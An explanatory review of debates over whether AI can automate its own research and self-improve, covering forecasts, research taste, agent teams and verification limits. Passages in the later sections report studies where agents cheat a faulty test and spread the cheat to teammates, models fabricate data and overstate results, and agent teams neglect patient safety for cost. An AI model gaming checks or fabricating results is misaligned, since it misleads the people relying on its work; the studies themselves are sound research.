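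The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Time horizons had grown faster than the two forecasters expected, and coding agents had become far more useful and popular.

The latest change was larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Even Kokotajlo, whose dates had been the earliest, had previously put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those figures,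 AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* had predicted would come five months later.

METR's range for the overall speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues warned that their hurried modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. The estimate is strong evidence that AI already helps a great deal, but it does little to show which skill is responsible, since faster coding and better choices of experiment would both speed up progress.

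Other researchers expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discussed whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not, while Erdil gave it about a 20% chance. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

### Objections to the model

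Coding and taste may not be separate skills. METR's forecasting model does not separate them, so METR uses it to predict when AI will automate research, not how fast progress will be afterwards. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggested that coding and taste could be two ends of one range, from small tasks to large ones. An AI that could run a coding project for months would then need much of what people call taste, because it would have to decide what to try next without asking. The time between automating coding and automating taste would be short, and excellent coding would be nearly enough for recursive self-improvement.

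The same commenter also objected that the model averages taste across a company, when the best few researchers probably matter more than their share of the headcount because they set the direction for everyone else. The forecasters agreed that a plain average was crude. They had meant to replace it but ran out of time, and a realistic version would have to track how much compute each person and each AI controls. Their model also leaves out the possibility that people and AI might choose experiments better together than either would alone.

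This objection affects the forecast in both directions. With the model's spread of ability, average taste is about 1.1, so replacing all of a company's researchers with equals of its best one would increase its research output about 3.4 times. If a few excellent people already steer most of the experiments, the company already gets much of that benefit, and AI that only equals them would add less. AI's taste would also take longer to matter, since replacing the weaker researchers would change few important decisions. But AI with better taste than those few people could improve the whole company's direction at once.

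The scale may also not hold above the human range. The commenter did not know whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good. The forecasters replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, so the gains shrink as AI approaches it. They also cited a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the human range as across the whole upper half. The survey is weak evidence for the scale within the human range and can't support it beyond that range.

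Karpathy's autoresearch gives a rough sense of how much judgement could help. Someone who knew in advance which 20 of the agent's roughly 700 experiments would succeed could have run only those, a 35-fold reduction that still falls short of 50-fold. The agent may also have learned something from the failed runs. To do better than 35-fold, an AI would need better ideas to choose from or more informative experiments. Good selection would help more on a list where successes were rarer.

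The remaining objection, from another commenter, is that taste is a learned sense of which experiments will be informative, and that people get it by running experiments or learning about other people's. Reading every textbook would give an AI a good start, but that knowledge goes out of date as research moves on to larger models and unfamiliar methods. In the AI Futures Model, an AI's taste instead depends only on effective compute, however many experiments the AI has seen.

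Kokotajlo accepts that current AI may learn less efficiently than people do and may lack their ability to keep learning on the job. But he thinks a company could make up for this by regularly updating the AI with training on the experience of all its deployed agents. An AI could learn from every experiment the company had ever run, while a person learns mostly from one career. Another commenter cited studies of AI-generated research ideas and judged that models from about 2024 were already close to a PhD student at a top institution. Baig, Joren and Benton found, however, that the best model they tested had only 60% accuracy at picking the safety proposal that experienced researchers preferred, compared with 77% for the researchers themselves.

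If taste does depend on experience, a taste-only singularity becomes harder to achieve. A company with a fixed number of machines can run only so many experiments, so its AI would gain experience at a limited rate, however clever it became. The AI could get around that limit by learning more from each result, or by learning things from small experiments that also hold for large ones.

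## The view that many fast, mediocre workers can make up for missing brilliance

Karpathy's agent found an improvement in only about one experiment out of 35, yet it still sped up a program that people had already tuned. Results like this support a third view of what recursive self-improvement needs. An AI might choose experiments no better than an ordinary researcher, but a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each thinking many times faster than a person. The copies would need no training, would work through the night and could share complete records of what they had tried. Together they might make as many discoveries as a small group of brilliant people, including discoveries that lead to better AI.

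Suppose one in ten of a top researcher's experiments leads to a discovery, compared with one in fifty of a mediocre researcher's. Ten discoveries would then take the top researcher 100 experiments and mediocre researchers 500, however many of them share the work. If the experiments take a lot of someone's time but little computing power, a company can make up the difference by adding mediocre researchers. But if its computers can run only 100 experiments, mediocre researchers will make two discoveries instead of ten.

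The larger search also produces more false alarms. Suppose that 2% of failed experiments look like successes by chance. The top researcher's 90 failures produce about two false discoveries alongside the ten real ones. The mediocre team's 490 failures produce about ten, so about half of its apparent discoveries are false. Repeating all 20 would expose most of the false ones and add only 20 experiments to the original 500, as long as someone thinks of doing it. Adding more mediocre researchers doesn't help with a discovery that needs an idea none of them would ever have.

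### Three imaginary companies

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with help from Lifland, compared three imaginary companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). All three have the same total computing power but very different staff:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
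| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has expanded quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| AI chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI workers think 50 times as fast as people, so one calendar year gives them 50 years of working time. The company has 10 million chips, but in each of those working years they do only as much computing as 200,000 chips would in a calendar year.

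Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess was 20 times. Anyone who expects much less from automation has to explain why reducing the speed, number and quality of staff would slow progress so much more than increasing them would speed it up.

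Cutting an input may do more harm than increasing it does good. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would grow far less with a hundredth of its water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt doubts that AI research works this way, because its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years and neither labour nor compute became useless. But researchers had those 12 years to adapt. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee and a single week to use them, and today's research methods suit neither condition. A company that had always worked that way would have developed better-suited methods and would lose less, so the matching gain for AutomatedCorp would be smaller too.

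A commenter on the post objected that some techniques may show no benefit in small models, so the number of experiments on models close to the largest size could limit progress. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could make its largest model smaller and run many experiments near that size. That model would use perhaps a thousandth of the training compute, a loss Greenblatt equated to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. That could be a good trade if research really went 20 times as fast.

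The main difficulty with the case for mediocre workers is that everyone at AutomatedCorp is world-class. We can roughly adjust for this using the AI Futures Model, which estimates that the best researchers get 3.7 times as much from their experiments as median ones. If AutomatedCorp had only median staff, a speed-up of 20 times would fall to about 5.4 times, and a speed-up of 10 times would fall to about 2.7. The exact figures are unreliable because the calculation combines two separate sets of guesses, but it suggests that most of the imagined speed-up depends on the quality of the staff and that the remaining speed-up would still be large.

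A few excellent people could recover some of the loss by directing the median workers, but they would have to keep up with workers who do a year's thinking in about a week.

### Interviews with AI researchers in 2024

An older set of interviews comes closer to separating numbers and speed from quality. In March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine full automation in Forethought's sense, with 30 equally capable copies of every employee thinking 30 times as fast. The computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) lists their estimates, which come to the following speed-ups:

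| Researcher | One of their own past projects | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3 times for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, about 3 times for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times for 10 years' worth |

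Forethought summarises the range of answers as 2 to 20 times. For the longest period each researcher considered, three of the five answers are close to three times, which is a small gain from 900 times the labour. That gain is also similar to AutomatedCorp's remaining speed-up without the world-class staff, although the imagined company in the interviews did have copies of its best people.

Most of the researchers thought the running time of experiments would be the main constraint. One said that experiments already had to wait for machines. The researchers expected larger gains from small experiments, which often take longer to code than to run. But one warned that running many small experiments would be of limited value if the results did not hold for larger models.

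The interviewed researchers disagreed most about organisation. Researcher 5 thought that better allocation of staff and machines would speed up a project by 5%, while Researcher 3 guessed a speedup of 10 to 100 times. One interviewee said that human companies communicate slowly and have teams that pursue work of doubtful value, and thought AI workers might avoid both problems. Another worried that extra workers might "just create more work for each other" by having to review one another's code.

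The interviewers knew the interviewees professionally and thought they were most representative of researchers who expected fairly quick progress. The answers reflect the very uncertain beliefs, in early 2024, of a few informed people, none of whom had experience managing hundreds of AI agents.

### More workers and faster workers

Having more workers is different from having faster ones. A project with ten steps, each requiring a week of thought and then a week of computing, takes 20 weeks if each step depends on the result of the last. Workers who think 50 times as fast finish it in a little over ten. Fifty times as many workers at ordinary speed may not finish it any sooner, because most of them have to wait for the previous result, though they could run 50 such projects side by side given enough machines. Neither change removes the ten weeks of computing, but fast workers could use that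 time to think harder about the next experiment.

Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this difference. They assume that going from 4,000 workers to 200,000 multiplies the labour by only 50^0.3, or about 3.2, while thinking 50 times as fast multiplies it by the full 50. Even their argument for huge AI workforces therefore depends much more on speed than on numbers.

AI workers also take up chips that could run experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine that each of the 200,000 fast workers needs about ten chips, so together they use a fifth of the company's 10 million. Doubling the workforce would leave a quarter less computing power for experiments and, at an exponent of 0.3, increase labour by only about 23%. In Redwood Research's formula for the speed of progress, the gain and the loss almost exactly cancel, so the company would do better to make its existing workers faster or more selective.

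The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that research has a more basic limit (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). A second factory can double the output of robots by doing exactly what the first one does, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because nobody needs to discover the same algorithm twice. More researchers help only if they can find different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

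Standard growth models include diminishing returns to research, but they assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to try improvements, test them and try again. How much research a society can do at once is therefore limited by its supply of researchers or by its tools and methods for dividing up their work and putting it back together, whichever is scarcer. Trammell calls these tools and methods "parallelization technology".

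Once AI does all the research, Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research labour and other inputs grows, the standard models hold, and progress can explode as they predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes but takes longer to do so.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of growth without producing self-sustaining acceleration.

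Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research. Copies of an AI can start with identical knowledge and share complete experiment logs, so Trammell expects that automation could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But copies with identical knowledge would also have similar blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

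Similar blind spots particularly weaken the case for mediocre workers. In the invented example, 500 experiments produced ten discoveries only because all 500 were different. If copies of one model proposed the same 100 experiments five times over, the company would run 500 experiments but make only two discoveries. Greenblatt and Lifland explicitly assume that AutomatedCorp has solved this problem. Trammell proposes to measure it by giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined task, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. The results would show when additional agents start to mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools delay this.

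### Managing a team of agents

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering. In the paper's version, the effort spent on communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Organisations avoid most of this effort by appointing managers, so that few pairs need to talk. Someone then has to be good at dividing up the job, spotting duplicated work and checking that the parts fit together, and an AI could do this badly even if it were an excellent programmer.

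Agents can already build large programs together when the job is well defined. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system, for about $20,000. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) explains that agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to work as long-lived peers with no obvious hierarchy.

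Even a team with a manager can neglect problems that a single agent would fix. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with the patients in the test, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

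Teams prioritised cost much more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams' sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than single agents'. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A more capable model therefore does not reliably make a better team.

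Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer concentrated on one part, so teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to notice harmful results, or to fix the ones they noticed. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less in the recommender task. Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file.

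A program that treats fewer patients also saves money, so the teams were not simply less competent. But research could suffer from the same neglect. In the invented project on the ordering of mathematics problems, one agent might write the sorting program, another run the training and a third draw the charts. All three could do their jobs well without anyone checking whether missing duplicates had caused the result. The remedy lends some support to the case for mediocre workers, because it required clearly assigned responsibility and no extra brilliance.

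A shared record of everyone's work can also spread cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% when the team's record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

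Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents who saw a cheat in the record then cheated themselves. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

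A large team could catch many mistakes by comparing results if its workers made them independently, but when workers copy one another's shortcuts, a thousand agents may agree on the same wrong answer. The choice of model also matters a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings helped too. In one experiment with a single planted cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and gave every agent a problem with a faulty test, so cheating rates in ordinary research teams could be much lower.

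### The Fermat and finite-simple-groups proofs

The most impressive work by large agent teams so far is in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. Anthropic reports that the agents finished in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

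Earlier attempts had failed because of poor coordination. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and, according to the Columbia University lab DAPLab (2026), duplicated one another's work. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, a Columbia platform that keeps a map of all the theorems and their dependencies. Agents used the map to choose what to prove next and searched plain-language descriptions for results they could reuse. Prove2Me is a good example of Trammell's parallelization technology because it let many agents contribute to a proof too large for any one of them.

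The agents also did much of the managing. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how they checked whether each other's statements were true before any agent tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early. One agent noticed that a step another had expected to take days depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics.

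*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a much larger team of 1,000 agents that had reproduced the proof by November, using general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that this took 30 hours, about a ninth of the original 11 days. The agents also ran on a newer model, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the speedup came from using more agents.

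An even longer proof followed in October. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that rewrote it in Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines. People were more involved than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, name 31 contributors and say that they gave the agents an initial blueprint. The work went beyond transcription, because the project had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record and work around a problem in one published argument.

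Both projects show that agent teams can divide up an enormous job and combine the results in weeks. They are weaker evidence that the workers can be mediocre. The model behind the first Fermat proof was roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which was among the best available. Mathematicians had also found the proofs beforehand, so the agents did not have to choose a theorem worth proving or discover the main ideas. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* reports that Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician with a grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

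Proofs are also unusually easy to divide among agents. Once Lean has checked a theorem's proof, the theorem stays proved whatever the other agents do, and anyone can build on it. Improvements to AI training are less dependable, because two changes that each help on their own may not help together. Lean can reject bad proofs from a thousand additional agents at little expense, while an AI company has to pay for training runs to find out which of a thousand new ideas are bad.

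## The view that skills must carry over to unmeasured work and other fields

The proof projects worked because Lean could reject a wrong step in any branch of mathematics. Most of what people want from a better AI has no such check. A model could write excellent code, choose experiments well and run in thousands of copies, yet fail to improve its successors if those skills did not carry over to work that nobody knows how to score.

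An AI trained on checkable tasks also has to do the parts of research that have no score, such as deciding whether a surprising result is real. Otherwise, people have to keep setting goals and judging results, and the AI can't improve itself without them. An AI that excels at AI research also has to make its successors better at law, medicine and whatever else people want from them. If it can't, self-improvement could still continue, but it would produce models that were better mainly at building models.

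AIDE²'s gains on weather forecasting crossed into another field, but that task still came with a score.

### Newman's argument about breadth

The software engineer and writer Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the forecast's early dates require AI to speed up almost every part of AI development. For each step after the superhuman coder, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI tools or more computing power, then how much AI would speed up the work. Newman lists their median estimates, and dividing one by the other gives the last column:

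| Step | Years for people without AI | Speed-up at the start of the step | Years at that speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 times | 0.7 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 times | 0.8 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at every cognitive task | 95 | 250 times | 0.4 |

More than a century of work shrinks to under two years, and to less if the speed-up grows during each step. But if 1% of the work in the last step stays at human speed, then by Amdahl's law that step's speed-up falls from 250 times to about 72, and the step takes 16 months instead of less than five. If 10% stays at human speed, it takes almost ten years.

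Newman expects some of the work to stay slow because AI R&D includes much more than experiments. People also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and try models out informally. Legal analysis and business planning may each need their own methods for producing training data and judging answers, probably with help from experts. Newman doubts that a company could quickly improve a model at a subjective task if nobody can reliably judge the model's output, however much of its other research the company had automated. Newman also suspects that the easiest tasks to test, such as those behind the forecast, are the easiest to train for.

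Newman accepted the reply that a "superhuman AI researcher" has, by definition, no weak skill that would hold up research, but this left open which skills the definition covers. Greenblatt thought such an AI would probably have to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Startled, Newman asked why vision was exempt and whether the AI would need to be a superhuman creative writer to improve later models' writing.

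Greenblatt thought recursive self-improvement would not require skills that carry over to other fields. Human researchers have improved models' writing without being great writers, and the internet has a vast amount of text to learn from. In Greenblatt's view, expertise from outside computing matters mainly for getting data from people, and an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could quickly pick up the rest.

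The comparison with human researchers is only partly reassuring. A researcher who can't write a good story can still ask readers which of two stories they prefer. An AI that replaced both the researcher and the readers would have to judge stories reliably, even if it never wrote one. So an AI may not need to perform expertly in every field it improves, but it needs access to good judgement in that field, either its own or someone else's.

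Lifland expected a smaller gap between coding and other work than Newman did, because coding projects that take months also have few easy checks along the way and often have vague goals. But those features would also make a superhuman coder harder to build.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks AI will become central to its own development without setting off an intelligence explosion. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind predictions of an explosion: models can keep producing better models, each improvement is bigger than the last, and no new friction slows the process. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

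Much of the loss occurs because AI can automate only narrow research. Karpathy's autoresearch lowers one number, the model's error in predicting text. But people don't always find a model with lower error more useful, and nobody knows how much economic value further reductions will bring. Later stages of training use tasks that can also serve as tests, which ties the scores more directly to particular skills. Even there, Lambert sees a big leap from getting better at some tasks to getting better at designing experiments and building models. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly concludes that stronger agents do not necessarily bring stronger mechanisms of improvement.

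Good researchers also have to make many ideas work together. An agent can often raise one score by letting others fall, but a company needs a model that gets better at programming without getting worse at conversation. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model must not lose ability elsewhere. A benchmark that tests whether an agent can improve one skill of a small model leaves out most of that difficulty.

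Adding agents and computing power brings its own losses, because more of the work repeats what others have done. Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Leading models are already very complex to build and are getting more so, which could cancel some of the help from better AI.

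Lambert made this forecast in March 2026. METR's estimate in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled seems to count against his forecast of straight-line progress. But Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes that result as progress on well-scoped tasks, where Lambert also expected AI to do well. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that many of METR's measures came from benchmarks whose answers software can check. Companies train models on similar tasks, so better results on these benchmarks do not show that models have gained the other skills needed for self-improvement.

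### Where self-improvement has worked

Research gives some support to the idea that improvement depends on checking. Chen, Wang and Qu collected 1,250 papers for their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*. They rank the signals used to judge whether a system has improved, from formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher. Models that train on their own output do well in code and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and worse where it can't.

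Chen and colleagues describe a test in which nine language models revised their own translations of literary works across seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, but less consistently improved how well the translations conveyed the original meaning. A system that judged its translations only by how well they read would have recorded steady progress and missed this weakness.

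The ranking is a pattern that three researchers noticed rather than measured. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that the survey describes the quality of feedback without quantifying it and sorts papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts. One person did the sorting and corrections. The survey also covers only published work, and AI companies may keep their best methods secret.

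*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) measures a similar pattern. It compares the number of self-improvement loops researchers have closed in each field with the field's place on a five-step scale of verification, and finds a correlation of −0.75. It concludes that "verification, not capability, sets the frontier", but the correlation can't establish that much. As the paper explains, people build loops where they are easy to build, and easy checking makes them easier to build. Fields without good checks may have few loops because loops would fail there, or because hardly anyone has tried.

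Better checks would also solve only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues divide setting a research direction into checking whether an idea worked and choosing which ideas are worth checking. Their ranking applies only to the checking. An AI with a perfect test for every proposed training method would still have to decide whether the company most needed a faster model, a more honest one or one that tutors better.

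### Research with no honest way to finish

Research also requires knowing when to stop, which an AI system can't learn from tasks that always have an answer. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested this by giving seven models 33 scientific assignments that an honest researcher could not complete, for a total of 231 runs. One assignment asked for an analysis of a data file that had column headings but no data. The only correct response was to report the problem and stop.

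Human graders found problems in 34.2% of the runs. They classed 15.6% as explicit misconduct and the others as unsound or incomplete work. When data were missing, all seven models made some up and differed only in whether they admitted it. Given the empty file, Claude reported loading 2,400 rows of machine readings, described four pumps and compressors that did not exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

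In other cases, a model recognised the problem but did not act on it. Gemini had to estimate how much advertising raised a retailer's sales, but the retailer had set each month's advertising budget as a share of the previous month's sales. Gemini recognised that this made cause and effect hard to separate, but chose a simpler analysis anyway and claimed a return of about 1,099%.

The models did much better on familiar rules, and none of them tuned its work on the test data or reported only its favourable scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have learned explicit rules of data science but have had too little training in when to stop. Pressure in the instructions explained only part of the behaviour. When the researchers removed the demand to complete the task, the models invented data just as often but were mostly more open about it, and undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to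 3.2%.

Every assignment contained a trap, so the one-third failure rate does not carry over to ordinary research. The models were also older, such as GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers by more recent agents and finds large differences between them. The agent using GPT-6 Astra had no failures on criteria that compare what a paper says with what its code did. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 16% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%, while six other agents failed between 56% and 84%. Overt cheating was rare, with hard-coded results in about 1% of the relevant checks.

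Astra's result suggests that training can fix at least this fault. A judge can find this fault by comparing two documents, but it is much harder to check whether the experiment was worth doing. Tests that withhold the score give more direct evidence about that.

### Reed's sealed laboratory

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies the law to an imagined laboratory that has automated all its AI research but has little contact with the rest of the economy. The laboratory's automated researchers keep raising their test scores and seem to be approaching superintelligence. Reed expects many of the gains to disappear when the models leave the laboratory, because the researchers have been improving the scores rather than the abilities the scores are meant to measure.

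Reed argues that models become good at what they practise, and that programming is unusual because the internet contains an enormous record of the work itself. For most jobs, it contains only descriptions and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", Reed writes. Github is a website where programmers share code, and a Series B is a round of funding for a young company. In this view, training a model on books about negotiation is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

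A common reply is that future AI will learn far more from each example. Reed answers that no improvement in efficiency helps when there are no examples. Simulation could supply some, but the laboratory would need a way to tell whether skill in the simulation carried over to real work. This is difficult even in programming. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-Bench solutions that automatic graders accept, and a laboratory that saw only the grades could not tell which solutions needed fixing.

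Some information does not exist until people act. Customers reveal what they want by buying a product or not buying it, and Reed argues that even a very intelligent simulator could not predict their choices. The argument applies well to business and politics but poorly to engineering, because the laws of physics do not depend on anyone's preferences.

Reed warns of the essay's "bombastic claims" and calls the claim about missing data partly a guess. The sealed laboratory is also an extreme case, since AI companies have customers who bring them new problems every day. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible and expects it to come through this slow contact with the world. If Reed is right, progress in other fields would depend on how fast companies could deploy AI and collect the results, and faster research inside the laboratory would help much less.

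### Expert-built training tasks

AI companies already pay for some of the experience that an AI system would not get in a sealed laboratory. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes "an entire supply chain" of firms that build training environments, artificial workplaces where a model practises a task. Some environments teach models to use a web browser, and others teach them to build financial models in Excel.

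In the spreadsheet case, a programmer can easily check that the formulas run and the columns add up. Someone who has done the job also knows that a sensible-looking growth rate may be absurd for a supermarket, that a lender will look at debt repayments first, and that junior analysts tend to count the same cost twice. The expert uses this knowledge to choose the task, the documents that come with it and the grading rules. Work that previously had no score can then be checked, so the model can practise it thousands of times without the expert.

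The process is slow. According to Reed, Mechanize, which builds environments, says one engineer spends a week on each, fixing a single failure observed in a leading model. At that pace, a thousand engineers would fix about 50,000 failures a year. Coding agents could cut the week to a day by writing most of the software, but someone would still have to notice the failure and know what good work looks like.

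Patel took this spending as a sign that the companies expected their models to generalise poorly, since a model that learned like a person would not need separate practice with every piece of office software. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A company might pay for Excel training because customers want the skill this year, even if it expected models that learned better to make that training unnecessary two years later.

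### Research first, other fields later

Patel changed position by November 2026 and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel still thinks models are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6, for example, can solve a famous open problem in mathematics but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. The new forecast depends on AI research being more like the mathematics than the video editing.

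Companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can find out by trying it, without an elegant theory of why it works. Patel thinks this makes AI research suit persistent solvers of well-defined problems better than mathematics does, since mathematicians also want understanding. AI could therefore automate its own research while still poor at most other jobs, then use that research to build a system that learns them.

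This answers Reed's argument only if better research produces better learning in general. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, offers two precedents in which a method tested on a narrow set of tasks proved useful far beyond it. Researchers designed the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also worked for writing text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use them in many other fields.

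In these examples, the method of learning carried over to new fields. The image generator still had to be trained on images, and training a system to translate did not teach it to draw. The precedents therefore support the claim that AI could invent generally useful methods while working on checkable problems. They provide less evidence about where the training data for each new field would come from.

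Patel replies that AI researchers without expertise in other fields already make most of the improvements to training data. With a Princeton student, Patel compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate artificial text, and an AI could learn to do both.

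Reed also believes that progress has come more from better data than from better algorithms, but concludes that AI companies will need the outside world. The disagreement is about which data will matter next. Patel's study covers the stage at which a model learns to predict huge collections of text that people had already written. The expert-built tasks belong to a later stage, where the work, such as a negotiation, was often never recorded, so better filters can't recover it.

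An AI might instead learn new jobs as it did them, as people do. Reed doubts that a sealed laboratory could develop this ability, because its researchers would lack varied real problems on which to compare learning methods. Patel proposes tests that need no contact with the economy, such as measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Another test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1700 and see how quickly it could work out general relativity.

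Such tests would measure learning more directly than most current benchmarks do. But a video game responds to every move and shows who won, while a manager may wait a year to find out whether a hire was a mistake and may never know what would have happened otherwise. A model could pass the video game test and still learn slowly from feedback that is delayed and incomplete.

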